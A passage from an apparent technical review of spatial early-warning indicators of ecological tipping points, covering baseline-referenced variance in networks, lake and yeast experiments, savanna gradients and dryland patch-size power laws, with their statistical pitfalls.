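| 0.001 | 2.0 | 0.72 |
| 0.0001 | 11.1 | 1.29 |

V hardly rises until it is no longer precise. Masuda also warns that random knocks can carry a system out of its state before λ gets as low as in the last rows. V works better when coupling is weak, because all patterns then slow down together and V behaves much as it does for separate lakes.

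The strongest signal in this example is in the average of the 100 units. Its variance over time increases 90-fold as λ falls from 1 to 0.01, while the spatial variance increases by 10%. Detecting the 90-fold increase requires observations on many dates.

A local problem is also easy to miss. If one of 100 separate units slows so much that its variance grows tenfold, V rises by only 9%. *SpatioTemporal Causal Network Diagnostics for Geographic Tipping Point Early Warning* (2026) describes the same difficulty for maps, where tipping can begin in a small area while its surroundings remain stable.

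### Subtracting each unit's own starting point

If lasting differences hide the fluctuations, an obvious remedy is to remove them. Baseline referencing subtracts each unit's own early value before computing a statistic across units. With a baseline averaged over ℓ early snapshots, the expected variance becomes

Var(shifts in the usual states since the baseline) + Φ + Φ₀/ℓ

where Φ₀ is the fluctuation part at the time of the baseline. The lasting differences present at the start are gone, Φ is untouched, and the last term is a constant cost of estimating the baseline from few readings. In the example with S = 9, five early readings per lake bring the number of lakes needed from about 500 down to about 50, provided that the usual states do not shift.

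Bandara and colleagues tested the method on 40 networks, six synthetic and 34 drawn from real data. The real ones ranged from the alliances and rivalries of 29 street gangs in Montreal to the collaborations of 6,927 researchers around the mathematician Paul Erdős. The researchers used only the connections from each network and simulated four models on them: units with a low and a high state, species that benefit one another, an epidemic, and genes that switch one another on. They applied pressure by raising or lowering either the strength of coupling or a stress on every unit, which gave ten realistic conditions.

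For each network and condition, they ran the simulation at 100 evenly spaced pressure settings, starting afresh each time, letting it settle and recording one reading per unit. The first five settings served as the baseline, and the analysis stopped before the first unit tipped. They then used a statistical test to compare one straight line through the indicator with two separate lines, one on each side of a break. The indicator succeeded only if two lines fit significantly better, the first did not fall and the second was steeper.

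The variance after subtraction passed in at least 85% of networks in eight of the ten conditions, and in 60% in the worst condition. Results were similar when the test received the settings one at a time, as a real monitor would. Baseline referencing did not fix skewness, kurtosis or Moran's I, which agrees with the theory because a fixed baseline does not change the shape of the shared mode.

Dividing by the baseline instead of subtracting it also helped, but less. Ratios suit units measured on different scales, but they become unstable when a baseline is near zero, as early use of AI often is. A firm that goes from using AI for 0.5% of tasks to 5% would have a ratio of 10, while one that goes from 20% to 40% would have a ratio of 2, although its increase in percentage points is more than four times as large.

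The researchers also found that observing about 20% of the units in a network gave nearly the same performance as observing all of them, and that choosing the units at random worked about as well as any of seven other rules. Using a fifth of the units raises the sampling error by a factor of about √5, or 2.2, but this mattered little because the test depends on the shape of a curve and not on its exact height. The method also needs no map of the connections, which helps with firms because nobody has a full record of which firms copy which.

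Finally, they compared one reading from every unit with repeated readings from one unit. They picked ten units at random in each network, took up to 200 readings from each at every setting and computed the variance over time. The single-unit variance did not perform as well as the subtracted spatial variance in any of the ten conditions. The comparison favored the spatial measure, though, because a randomly chosen unit may take little part in the shared mode, and the spatial measure could draw on thousands of units in the largest networks.

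The spatial measure also picks up differences in how far the units' usual states shift, which variance over time does not. In three of the four models the noise strength σ was 0.001. Even if the recovery rate λ fell to 0.01, a species' abundance would fluctuate with a standard deviation of about 0.007, in a model where healthy populations sit near 5 and count as collapsed at 1 or below. Most of the rise in the subtracted variance therefore probably came from these uneven shifts rather than from slower recovery.

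Such shifts accelerate before a fold, but they can also accelerate without one. Suppose half of all firms raise the share of tasks they hand to AI by one percentage point a month and the other half by three. After subtraction, the variance across a large set of firms is about 1, 4, 9 and 16 in the first four months. This variance rises faster each month without a tipping point or random shocks, and with enough months it would pass the test. All the simulated networks in the study tipped, so the success rates show how often the method detects a real approach to a tipping point. The researchers set the false-alarm rate at 5% for an indicator that follows a straight line, which does not cover firms that adopt at different speeds.

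The evidence also comes only from simulations, and Bandara and colleagues leave tests on real data to later work. Masuda is an author of all three network papers, which use largely the same models and networks.

The high success rates are compatible with the √2 limit because the limit applies to a single snapshot. The study followed a trend through as many as 100 settings. Each setting was a separate run, so the errors were independent and largely averaged out along the curve. Most settings were also far enough from the tipping point that the error was small, and unequal shifts in the usual states have no random error.

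Someone monitoring a real system observes one history, not 100 settings or separate runs. In that history, a slow shared mode keeps nearly the same γ from one date to the next. With a recovery rate of 0.05 a month, 95% of a deviation remains a month later, so twelve monthly snapshots may all contain nearly the same error. An outside event that hits every unit at once makes this worse by also moving the shared mode.

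## Have spatial indicators worked in real systems?

Spatial indicators have been tested less often on real systems than in simulations, and most of the careful tests took place in lakes. Researchers can deliberately push a small lake past a tipping point and keep a neighbouring lake as a control. In two such experiments, spatial indicators shifted before the lake changed. In a third, an indicator computed over time gave warning, but the spatial indicators gave little or none.

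### Tipping a lake on purpose

In *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation*, Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues (2017) added nutrients to a lake until cyanobacteria (blue-green algae) bloomed. They mapped the surface in fine detail with sensors on a boat. Before the bloom, spatial variance and the correlation between nearby points changed as theory predicts. No comparable changes occurred in a neighbouring lake that received no nutrients. The US Long Term Ecological Research (LTER) network, which includes both lakes, reports that skewness also rose steeply, as did a new index that increases when readings far above the rest become more common.

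Wind and currents mix a lake's water, and according to the formulas for exchange between cells, strong mixing should weaken the variance signal. The signal was still detectable. But a patch dense with cyanobacteria has already shifted to the new state, so part of the rise in variance may reflect the bloom starting in some places before others, as in Fernández and Fort's grazing model.

The other success came from the experiment in which researchers added largemouth bass to a lake in batches. In *Spatial early warning signals discerned from prey fish behavior*, Cline, Seekell and colleagues (2012) studied the small fish that bass eat, using daily catches from minnow traps around the shore. The number of prey fish fell by more than 80%. Cline, Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2014 that the spatial variance of the catches rose up to a year before the shift. A growing share of that variance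 lay in long waves along the shoreline, the spectral reddening described earlier. The reference lake showed neither change. In the 2012 analysis, correlation and skewness also gave warnings, but the long waves were the strongest indicator.

Cline and colleagues attribute these signals partly to behaviour. Prey fish left open water for shelter near the shore, where the traps stood, and the team had expected this movement to amplify the variance. Some of the rise in variance could therefore come from fish crowding into shelter, whether or not the food web was recovering more slowly from disturbances.

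### Measuring one lake in space and in time

In *Evaluating temporal and spatial early warning statistics of algal blooms*, Buelo, Pace and colleagues compared warning statistics from maps of a lake's surface with those from repeated readings at one spot. They fertilised one lake and left a neighbouring lake unfertilised. In both lakes, sensors on fixed rafts took frequent readings, and a moving platform mapped the surface on a series of dates. The fertilised lake had a large algal bloom, which crashed and was followed by a smaller one.

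The full paper, *Evaluating the performance of temporal and spatial early warning statistics* (2022), reports on standard deviation and autocorrelation, each computed over time and across the map. The standard deviation over time gave advance warning in most of the variables. Autocorrelation over time, standard deviation across the map and Moran's I, which measures autocorrelation across the map, gave little or none. The spatial indicators jumped from one sampling date to the next, and their values in the fertilised lake overlapped heavily with those in the untouched lake.

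The theory in the last two sections offers two explanations. In a well-mixed lake, the whole surface turns greener or clearer together, and a raft records this shared movement but spatial variance does not measure it. Each map also records the movement at only one moment, while a raft can record several swings over weeks.

Buelo and colleagues also measured how often the temporal indicators raised false alarms, using time series from this and earlier experiments, with and without added nutrients. Their method adds up evidence as readings arrive and triggers an alarm when the total passes a threshold. For the standard deviation, the alarm rate was 2.5 to 8.3 times higher in lakes heading for a bloom than in lakes that were not. If one lake in ten is heading for a bloom, an alarm raises the probability from 10% to between 22% and 48%, which justifies a closer look but leaves the outcome uncertain.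 For autocorrelation, no variable had a higher rate of true alarms than of false ones, so the alarms did not help predict blooms.

The standard deviation worked and autocorrelation did not, which is odd because slower recovery should raise both. Stronger random disturbances, however, raise only the standard deviation. Fertiliser gives a lake more algae, which cause larger daily swings in oxygen and pH, so the standard deviation may have tracked growing biological activity instead of slower recovery. Autocorrelation is also hard to estimate from short windows, so its failure does not rule out slower recovery. The difference may not matter to a lake manager, but it matters to anyone using the indicator on a different kind of system.

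*Assessing and comparing early warning signal performance in spatially-structured systems* found that spatial indicators generally outperformed temporal ones in its simulated systems, although the best choice varied by system. One lake cannot overturn that result, but wind mixes a lake far more thoroughly than the models described so far mix neighbouring cells.

Natural blooms give a similarly mixed picture. Ortiz (2019), in *Evaluation of temporal and spatial indicators of regime shifts in shallow lakes*, sampled Swan Lake, a shallow lake already overloaded with nutrients, every week through two blooms. The spatial standard deviation rose at these times:

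| Variable | First bloom | Second bloom |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorophyll | During the bloom | Four weeks before |
| Phycocyanin, a pigment of cyanobacteria | Before | During the bloom |
| Dissolved oxygen | Before | No expected response |
| pH | Before | No expected response |

Four of the eight cases gave a warning, and no variable gave one before both blooms. Spatial correlation rose for all four variables, but always during a bloom except once, when it rose for phycocyanin ten days before the first bloom. Oxygen and pH gave no warning of the second bloom because other organisms in the lake also affect them. In a separate analysis of four lakes, Ortiz found 86% of the possible temporal signals, on average two weeks before bloom conditions appeared. Those lakes had no experimental control, and Ortiz analysed the blooms after they had happened.

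### Yeast on the edge of collapse

Laboratory populations allow cleaner tests, because researchers can run many copies and find the tipping point by experiment. Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012), in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, did this with separate populations of budding yeast. Near the tipping point, population density fluctuated more widely and the fluctuations lasted longer. Like the study of 126 lakes, this experiment used separate units, but under conditions that made them as alike as possible.

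Dai, Korolev and Gore (2013), in *Slower Recovery in Space before Collapse of Connected Populations*, then linked populations in a row by moving some yeast between neighbours, and increased the pressure by diluting them more heavily. Indicators based on fluctuations rose before the collapse, but less than in isolated populations, as the formulas for exchanging cells predict.

They proposed a different indicator, the recovery length, which is the distance that connected populations need to return to normal next to a bad patch. In the linear model, suppose a bad patch keeps the edge of the row at a distance x₀ from its usual state. Further along, the deviation settles where spread from neighbours balances local recovery:

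D d²x/dr² = λx, which gives x(r) = x₀ exp(−r/√(D/λ))

Here r is the distance from the patch. The recovery length, √(D/λ), is the same quantity as the correlation distance, but an analyst can estimate it from a single steady profile instead of many random deviations. The formula does not include σ, the strength of the random disturbances.

In the yeast, the recovery length grew substantially before the collapse. Gore explains in *Early warning signs of population collapse* (2013) that researchers would measure it in nature by surveying density at a single moment, at increasing distances from a boundary between good and bad habitat. The boundary has to be sharp, and *A Generalized Spatial Measure for Resilience of Microbial Systems* notes that the method may fail where stress changes gradually, as when a toxin seeps into soil. The density profile then partly follows the stress, so its length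 no longer depends on recovery alone.

### From grassland to woodland

Eby, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) tested spatial indicators in the Serengeti-Mara region of Tanzania and Kenya, where their analysis suggests that grassland and woodland are alternative stable states. Because nobody can run a controlled experiment on a whole savanna, *Alternative stable states and spatial indicators of critical slowing down* uses a space-for-time substitution, computing the indicators along gradients from grassland to woodland with 30-metre vegetation data from 2000. The team first used a model to check that the indicators should rise along such a gradient. In the vegetation data, spatial variance, skewness, correlation between neighbours and the share of variance at long wavelengths all rose.

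Eby, Agrawal and colleagues also reported, in the earlier *Leading indicators of grassland to woodland transitions along a spatial gradient* (2014), that the indicators changed much more than average grass cover and worked best early in the decline of the grass. A simple mixture of grass and woodland pixels would behave the same way. If the woodland fraction p increases from 2% to 10%, grass cover falls only from 98% to 90%, but its variance, p(1 − p), becomes 4.6 times as large. The variance grows fastest at the start and stops growing when woodland reaches 50%. The skewness of grass cover also rises, from −6.9 to −2.7.

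Rising correlation and longer waves are better evidence, because they require similar pixels to lie close together. But trees also cluster where the soil suits them. The coarse-graining test described earlier can distinguish clustering from a random mixture, but it cannot show whether slow recovery or soil caused the clustering.

Even a genuine rise in a spatial indicator does not show how far away the threshold is. *Inferring critical thresholds of ecosystem transitions from spatial data* proposes a way to estimate the threshold from spatial variance and autocorrelation.

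### Plankton stations and fishing grounds

The food web of the central Baltic Sea changed abruptly in the late 1980s. Lindegren, Dakos and colleagues (2012), in *Early Detection of Ecosystem Regime Shifts*, tested whether data from monitoring stations could have given early warning of the change. They used spring records of two kinds of copepod (small crustaceans), *Pseudocalanus acuspes*, which declined during the shift, and *Acartia*, which became more abundant. They counted an indicator as a signal if it left the 95% range of its own past values.

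The coefficient of variation across stations rose above that range for *Pseudocalanus* one year before the shift, but for *Acartia* it fell below the range, and only after the shift. Lindegren and colleagues suspect that abundance explains the difference. If animals are scattered at random and the average catch falls from 100 to 25, the standard deviation falls from 10 to 5, so the coefficient of variation rises from 10% to 20% without any loss of resilience.

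A year before the shift, the p-value of the Moran's I test for correlation between stations rose above its usual range for both species. A higher p-value means weaker evidence of correlation, whereas slowing down should make nearby stations more alike. Lindegren and colleagues suggest that shrinking habitat had fragmented the populations, but they also say the peaks may have been natural variation and the warnings false. The earliest warning, two to four years before the shift, came from a test for breaks in the time series of average biomass, which uses no spatial information.

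Fisheries have provided few clean tests. Lindegren and colleagues cite a 2008 paper by Litzow, Urban and Laurel that links increased spatial variance to the reorganisation of two continental shelf ecosystems. But rising variance is a warning only if it starts early enough before the change. *Signatures of the collapse and incipient recovery of an overexploited marine ecosystem* did not test for rising variance because too few years of data preceded the collapse.

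### Soil, pixels and uneven pressure

Landscapes are less uniform than yeast cultures, and their lasting differences can be mistaken for a warning. Suppose the long line of cells from the second section, with σ and D both equal to 1, also has a fixed soil pattern with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours. As λ falls from 1 to 0.04, the total variance grows by a factor of only 1.8, compared with 5 on uniform ground. The correlation between neighbours rises from 0.79 to 0.85, instead of from 0.37 to 0.82. A healthy landscape on this soil is therefore almost as correlated as a failing landscape on uniform ground.

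Subtracting an early map removes the soil pattern only if the soil's effect on the vegetation stays the same. In a dry year, sandy patches turn brown first, so the spatial variance rises even if the vegetation would recover as fast as before.

Pixel size also affects the correlation between neighbouring pixels. If each pixel averages ten cells of the line without the soil pattern, the correlation rises from 0.06 to 0.33 as λ falls from 1 to 0.04. If a new satellite then measured single cells, the correlation in a healthy landscape would jump from 0.06 to 0.37, a larger rise than the one caused by the fall in λ. Coarse pixels do show a stronger rise in variance, about 16 times compared with 5 times for single cells, because averaging removes the short waves that respond little to λ. But maps with different pixel sizes are not comparable without a correction for pixel size. Extending a map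 has a similar effect if it brings in new soils and climates.

Pressure also varies from place to place, which can bring some patches to their tipping points earlier than others. In the Serengeti-Mara study, the rainfall data had a resolution of 2.5 kilometres, so each rainfall cell covered about 7,000 vegetation pixels. The data do not show differences in rainfall or grazing within a cell.

In the simulations in *Slow Recovery from Local Disturbances*, average recovery from local disturbances slowed as harvesting approached the point of collapse, even when growth rates varied across the landscape. But individual recoveries varied widely, depending on the location and size of the disturbance and on how many neighbours the disturbed place had. Knowing any of these could reduce the scatter. Studies that measure recovery directly from satellite records also have to deal with this variation.

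### Opinions and behaviour

Dakos and colleagues collected 229 papers, of which about 27 (12%) came from the social sciences. These covered politics, social behaviour, transport and financial markets. None used spatial data, and none reported a negative result. The search covered papers up to early 2023 and relied on phrases such as "tipping point" and "early warning", so it could have missed studies of opinion that used other terms.

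A spatial test of falling trust in vaccines would need repeated surveys from before a collapse in uptake, both in places where uptake later fell and in places where it held. The units could be districts, and the state could be the share of parents willing to vaccinate. Simulating the spread of vaccine refusal would not be enough, even on a real network of contacts, because it would not show whether the method works on real people. The network tests by Bandara and colleagues have this limit.

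Opinion data would have a version of the soil problem too. People often choose friends who think as they do, and like-minded families may live near one another, so neighbours' views would be correlated long before any tipping point. Data on firms' use of AI would have the same problem, because firms in the same industry have similar work to hand over to it.

### Cases chosen because they tipped

The Swan Lake and Baltic studies looked back at changes that had already happened, and in the lake and yeast experiments the researchers caused the change. Buelo and colleagues point out that earlier field tests concentrated on systems known to be approaching a bloom. Such tests can show how often an indicator rises before a shift, but not how often it rises when no shift follows. A single reference lake gives only a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate.

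Trying several indicators further raises the chance of an apparent success. Suppose an analyst follows four variables with two indicators each, as Ortiz did in Swan Lake, and each of the eight results has a 5% probability of rising by chance. If they are independent, at least one will rise 34% of the time. An analyst who already knows the date of the shift can easily read that rise as a warning.

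Selecting systems that collapsed can even create the signal. A system whose recovery rate never changes can still tip after a run of unfavourable random shocks. Its record then ends with an unusually long drift towards the edge, which raises both the variance and φ in the final window. The study leaves out other records of the same system in which the drift reversed. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe how this problem affects analysis of the Northwest Atlantic cod collapse in the early 1990s. Variance and autocorrelation rose in the decade before the collapse, but Boettiger and Hastings could not distinguish these trends from noise in a system with no tipping point ahead.

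Broader samples give less encouraging results. An analysis of plankton data from lakes around the world found few true tipping points, and most indicators predicted abrupt change no better than chance. Combining several variables helped slightly. A study of 24,452 US lakes over 34 years found that climate affected algae in 34% of them. Only 13% of those, or about 4% of all the lakes, had the potential for a lasting shift. If tipping is that rare, even a small false-alarm rate would produce more false warnings than true ones.

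A stricter test is to set the alarm threshold in advance and act on it before anyone knows the outcome. The University of Virginia's *Scientists Develop Early-Warning System for Toxic Algae Blooms* describes such an experiment, led by Pace. The researchers gradually enriched one lake and stopped when its readings crossed preset limits. Algae growth quickly declined, and conditions became similar to those in an untouched lake nearby. A third lake, which they kept enriching, developed a large bloom more than two weeks after the first warnings. None of the spatial indicators in the tests above has been used to trigger a decision in this way.

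## Do the sizes of vegetation patches warn of desertification?

In drylands, plants grow in clumps separated by bare soil, and an aerial image shows the size of each clump. Ecologists have proposed using these sizes to warn that the land is about to become desert. This indicator depends on how values are arranged in space as well as on the values themselves, unlike the variance of measurements across a lake's surface.

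### Patches of every size

A shrub drops seeds close by. It also shades the soil around it and helps rain soak in, so seedlings do better beside an established plant than in the open. Ecologists call this local facilitation. Patches grow at their edges, merge when they meet and split when a plant in a narrow stretch dies. Nothing in this process sets a typical size, so the landscape ends up with many small patches and a few very large ones.

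The usual description of such a landscape is a power law:

N(S) = C S^(−γ)

where N(S) is the number of patches of size S, C is a constant and the exponent γ sets how quickly large patches become rare. If γ is 1.2, patches ten times as long are about 16 times as rare. A landscape with 1,600 patches 10 centimetres long would have about 100 that are 1 metre long and 6 that are 10 metres long. On logarithmic axes, these counts form a straight line.

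A truncated power law loses its largest patches:

N(S) = C S^(−γ) exp(−S/Sₓ)

The cut-off Sₓ is the patch size above which counts fall faster than the power law predicts. If Sₓ were 1 metre, the same landscape would have about 1,450 patches of 10 centimetres, 37 of 1 metre and none of 10 metres.

Kéfi, Rietkerk and colleagues (2007), in *Spatial vegetation patterns and imminent desertification in Mediterranean arid ecosystems*, reproduced both shapes with a simulated grid of 100 by 100 cells. Each cell is vegetated, empty or degraded, which means that erosion or a soil crust stops seeds from sprouting there. The cells change state at these rates:

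| Change | Rate |
|---|---|
| Vegetated to empty | m, which grazing increases |
| Empty to vegetated | Higher with more plants nearby, lower with dryness and competition |
| Empty to degraded | d |
| Degraded to empty | r + f × (share of the four neighbours with plants) |

The parameter f sets the strength of facilitation. In the runs with increasing grazing, r was 0.0001 and f was 0.9. A degraded cell with no plants beside it therefore took 10,000 time steps to recover on average, while a cell with one vegetated neighbour took between four and five.

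When plants die more often, gaps open faster than the surrounding plants can close them, and some gaps degrade before a seed arrives. Large patches are often held together by narrow stretches, so a few deaths can split one into several pieces. Raising the mortality rate m from 0.12 to 0.15 changed the patch-size distribution from a pure power law to a truncated one. As the simulated climate became drier, vegetation cover fell smoothly to zero under light grazing but collapsed abruptly under heavy grazing. Truncation appeared shortly before the desert state in both cases, so it does not show whether the coming change will be gradual or abrupt.

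### The Mediterranean and the Kalahari

Kéfi and colleagues then looked for the same shapes at nine sites in Spain, Greece and Morocco, with light, medium and heavy grazing in each country. They laid out 30 lines of 16 or 32 metres at each site and counted each stretch completely covered by plants as one patch. Patch sizes at the three lightly grazed sites fitted a pure power law, with exponents between 1.06 and 1.23. Those at the other six fitted truncated power laws, with cut-offs between 86 and 254 centimetres.

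If one site in each country followed the pure power law for reasons unrelated to grazing, the chance that it would be the lightly grazed site in all three countries is one in 27, so the association with grazing is probably real. But none of the nine sites became a desert. The link between truncation and collapse comes from the model, and the researchers left open what truncation means in the field. Grazing levels were also relative to each country. The heavily grazed Spanish site carried 0.46 animals per hectare, about half as many as the lightly grazed Moroccan one.

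The second study, *Positive feedbacks promote power-law clustering of Kalahari vegetation* by Scanlon, Caylor and colleagues, also appeared in 2007. It used satellite images of tree canopies in southern Africa, where tree cover ranged from 65% down to 4%. Cluster sizes followed power laws across this range, with no sign of a threshold. If trees were scattered at random at 4% cover, about 85% of the occupied cells would have no occupied neighbour, so the trees must have been strongly clustered to produce a power law there. This complicates the use of patch sizes as a warning. Either the sparsest savanna was close to collapse and its patch sizes did not show it, or cover can fall to 4% without a collapse being near.

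Staver, Asner and colleagues (2019), in *Spatial patterning among savanna trees in high-resolution, spatially extensive data*, found power laws whose parameters did not vary with the environment. If the parameters are the same in wet and dry places, they cannot measure how much stress a place is under.

### The order in which patterns appear

In *Robust scaling in ecosystems and the meltdown of patch size distributions*, Kéfi, Rietkerk and colleagues (2011) produced such a pattern by chance. Four years earlier, Kéfi had told Science News, for *Beating the Bush for Patterns*, that these patterns "cannot happen by chance." The team filled a grid at random, with no interaction between neighbours, and reduced the share of occupied cells. They reported the following changes in the patterns.

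| Share of cells occupied | Pattern on the random grid |
|---|---|
| Above about 59% | One patch reaches across the whole grid, with small ones around it |
| About 59% to 54% | Sizes look like a pure power law |
| About 54% to 40% | Sizes follow a power law with a cut-off |
| Below about 40% | A cut-off remains, and empty ground connects across the grid |

The percolation point is the level of vegetation cover at which a patch large enough to cross the grid appears or disappears. Power laws arise there because patches of every size are close to joining up. A small drop in cover, from 60% to 58%, is enough to disconnect the grid.

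The dryland model, a model of a mussel bed exposed to waves, and a predator-prey model all had local interactions, and all three went through the same stages in the same order as stress increased. Local interactions produced more large patches than the random grid had at the same cover, and they changed the width of each stage. Kéfi and colleagues therefore propose using the order of stages as a relative measure of how far a system is from extinction.

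Their random grid has no tipping point, because its cover changes smoothly with the rates at which cells fill and empty, yet it passes through every stage. The sequence can therefore show that plants are becoming sparser and less connected without showing that a collapse is near. The researchers say that the boundaries between stages depend on the size of the map and the statistical test. They also warn against ranking different ecosystems by pattern, since a very dry one may naturally have little cover. Comparisons make most sense within one ecosystem, between dates or between places with the same species, soil and climate.

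### Measuring patches and fitting the law

To count patches, an analyst first classes each pixel as vegetated or bare. In the studies by Kéfi and colleagues, two vegetated cells belong to the same patch if they share an edge. *Synthetic soil crusts against green-desert transitions* uses a burning algorithm, which starts at one vegetated cell, marks every vegetated cell connected to it, counts the marked cells and then repeats the process from an unmarked one. If cells that touch only at a corner also count as connected, separate patches merge and the largest ones grow, so results from the two rules are not comparable. Patch sizes are also unreliable unless the pixels are about the size of one plant or smaller than the smallest patch.

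Suppose an image contains ten patches, with areas of 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.8, 2.2, 2.9, 4, 6.7 and 20 square metres. These are typical of a power law with an exponent of 2 and a smallest size of 1. For such a law, the probability density of a patch of size x is

p(x) = ((α − 1)/x_min) × (x/x_min)^(−α)

where x_min is the smallest size to which the law applies and α is the exponent, the same quantity as γ above. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the α that makes the observed sizes most probable. Multiplying the ten densities, taking the logarithm and setting its slope to zero gives

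α = 1 + n / Σ ln(x/x_min)

The ten logarithms add up to 9.67, so α = 1 + 10/9.67 = 2.03. The standard error is about (α − 1)/√n, or 0.33, and reducing it to 0.05 would take about 430 patches.

An older method groups the patches into size classes and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the counts. With classes 1 square metre wide, the list gives five patches in the first class, two in the second and one each in the classes that start at 4, 6 and 20 square metres. The fit leaves out all the other classes because they are empty and zero has no logarithm, although they are the evidence that large patches are rare. The line through the five points gives an exponent of 0.57 instead of 2.

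The error usually shrinks with more patches, but it directly affects the warning. Kéfi, Alados and colleagues, in *Is the patch size distribution of vegetation a suitable indicator of desertification* (2010), note that the same data can favour a pure power law with one class width and a truncated one with another. Both the 2007 Mediterranean study and the 2011 simulations used least-squares fits on logarithmic axes. The 2011 team acknowledged the bias but knew of no maximum-likelihood method for the truncated law.

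The Mediterranean analysis also left out every patch size that occurred only once, to reduce the effect of the different line lengths. Large patches are the most likely to occur only once, so this step removes some of the data that matter most. In the list above, removing just the 20-square-metre patch raises α from 2.03 to 2.35.

Likelihoods can also be used to compare different laws. The ten sizes are about 12 times as probable under the fitted power law as under a fitted exponential law, which has a typical size. The truncated law is harder to judge because it includes the pure power law as a special case and so never fits worse. The Akaike information criterion, 2k − 2 ln L, corrects for this by penalizing each of the k fitted parameters, where L is the likelihood. The law with the lowest score is preferred. Because the truncated law has one more parameter, its ln L must be more than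 1 higher for it to be preferred over the pure law.

*Community plant height modulated by aridity promotes spatial vegetation patterns*, a study of the Alxa plateau in northwest China, mentions the log-normal as another candidate distribution. A log-normal also curves downwards on logarithmic axes, so it is easy to mistake for a truncated power law. The best-scoring distribution may still fit the data poorly, so its fit needs a separate check.

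### Cover, connection and collapse

Maestre and Escudero tested the idea in 2009 on 29 steppes along a rainfall gradient in southeast Spain. All 29 had truncated patch-size distributions. They compared the exponents with soil measurements and concluded that patch sizes were not directly related to desertification, and that total plant cover was better to monitor.

Kéfi and colleagues replied that the exponent, γ, was the wrong thing to compare. In their Mediterranean data, it fell between medium and heavy grazing in Spain but rose in Greece and Morocco. The comparison left out the cut-off, Sₓ, which measures the size at which large patches go missing. The fitted exponent was also negative at 22 of the 29 steppes, which means that patches become more common with size until they reach −γSₓ. With γ at −0.5 and a cut-off of 100 centimetres, the most common length would be 50 centimetres. Such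 sites have a typical patch size, so they may need a different indicator.

The reply defends the hypothesis but leaves it with little practical use. If all 29 steppes already have truncated patch-size distributions, the shift from pure to truncated cannot rank them, and Kéfi and colleagues concede that nobody has a criterion for ranking them. They advise continued but cautious use of cover. They object to relying on cover alone because an abrupt collapse can begin at a cover that nobody knows in advance. Patterns can also change sharply while cover hardly changes, and two sites with the same cover can lose different amounts of water and soil.

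Earlier work had varied stress and the strength of local positive feedback together. Sankaran, Majumder and colleagues (2019), in *Clustering and correlations*, used a model that could vary them independently. Depending on the feedback, patch sizes could follow a power law at any distance from collapse. With strong feedback, the model could collapse without first losing the power law. A likely reason is that clustered plants connect across a landscape at a lower cover than scattered ones, so the collapse can come before the large patches break up.

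Strong feedback also makes an abrupt collapse more likely, so the indicator may fail in the systems where people most need it. Sankaran and colleagues also found that patch sizes are unrelated to critical slowing down. Slowing down does produce a power law near the threshold, but in the way spatial covariance fades with distance.

The direction of the change also varies between ecosystems. Kéfi and colleagues' 2014 guide notes that degrading salt marshes showed the opposite of the Mediterranean pattern, because different processes form their patches. *Phase transition in a dryland shrub–grass ecosystem* reports enlarged shrub patches at the edge of the desert. In the Mediterranean the warning is the loss of a power law, but *Microclimate feedbacks sustain power law clustering of encroaching coastal woody vegetation* (Huang, Tuley and colleagues, 2021) links the presence of one to a nearby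 transition on a North American coast where woody plants are spreading.

### Stripes, spots and escape from tipping

Some drylands have regularly spaced patches of similar size. Plants help water soak in beneath them but draw it away from the ground further out, so they help their close neighbours and compete with more distant ones. Strong competition favours regular patches, while strong help between neighbours favours irregular ones. A regular pattern can be identified by a peak in the spectrum of a vegetation map at the spacing of the patches.

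In models on flat ground, vegetation patterns change in a fixed order as rainfall decreases. Gaps open in continuous vegetation and join into labyrinths, then only spots of vegetation remain, and finally the land is bare. On slopes, plants form bands that grow farther apart. Rietkerk and colleagues (2004) therefore proposed that these patterns could predict an imminent shift. They expected hysteresis, so later rain may not bring lost spots back.

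In 2021, a team led by Rietkerk offered a more hopeful reading of the patterns. It argued that pattern formation can let an ecosystem evade a tipping point, which would make the patterns a sign of resilience. Bare ground supplies water to the plants beside it. If plants cover a quarter of the land and all the rain reaches them, 200 millimetres of rain gives them the equivalent of 800. Vegetation can then survive in a climate too dry for continuous cover, and it can thin out gradually instead of vanishing suddenly. The two readings are partly compatible, because spots can be the last stage before desert and still survive drier conditions than the continuous vegetation they replaced.

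Recent work has not settled the question. Kéfi and colleagues (2024) used field surveys from around the world, models and satellite images, and found that healthy drylands adjust their spatial structure when water is short, while degraded ones do not. If so, the warning would be a pattern that stays the same as stress grows, rather than one that changes. Dong, Richardson and Muneepeerakul (2026), in *Evolution shapes ecosystem resilience through spatial self-organization*, conclude that evolution helps drylands mainly by making their patterns more flexible, and less by making plants more tolerant of drought.

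According to *Global remote sensing reveals vegetation clustering as a physical footprint* (2026), models disagree about how uneven ground affects vegetation. Some predict that it makes vegetation more resilient and can prevent a catastrophic shift. Others, which also let conditions differ by direction, predict less resilience. *Intermittent precipitation and spatial Allee effects drive irregular vegetation patterns* (2026) attributes irregular patches to rain that comes in bursts and to plants that do poorly when they are too sparse. According to *Formation of spatial vegetation patterns in heterogeneous environments*, two places may differ in the regularity of their patterns simply because one has more varied ground.

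### Clustering of edges

Another indicator, spatial heteroskedasticity, measures where a map is most variable. Seekell and Dakos (2015), in *Heteroskedasticity as a leading indicator of desertification in spatially explicit data*, subtract the average of each cell's neighbours from the cell's value and square the result. The square is zero inside a patch or on open ground. At a straight edge, where three of a plant's eight neighbours are bare, it is (1 − 5/8)², or 0.14. Seekell and Dakos then compute Moran's I, which measures how alike neighbours are, on the squared values. The indicator rises when edges lie closer together.

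They tested the indicator on ten snapshots from each of two simulated drylands, one with patches of every size and one with regular patches. It rose almost without interruption in both, whichever snapshot the analysis began with. Ordinary spatial correlation was less dependable. In the dryland with regular patches, it rose across all ten snapshots but fell if the analysis began after the first.

The test gives a positive value even on random data. Seekell and Dakos applied it to random grids of 100 by 100 cells and got an average value of 0.033, with an average p-value of 0.001. The method creates this value because adjacent cells share neighbours, so subtracting the neighbours' average makes the results for adjacent cells correlated. For normally distributed random data, the correlation of the squares works out at 0.033, the same as the reported average. Seekell and Dakos recommend requiring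 a value above zero and a strong upward trend, but random data would pass the first condition. The study also gives no false-alarm rate, because both simulated landscapes were heading for desert.

### Estimating the distance from one image

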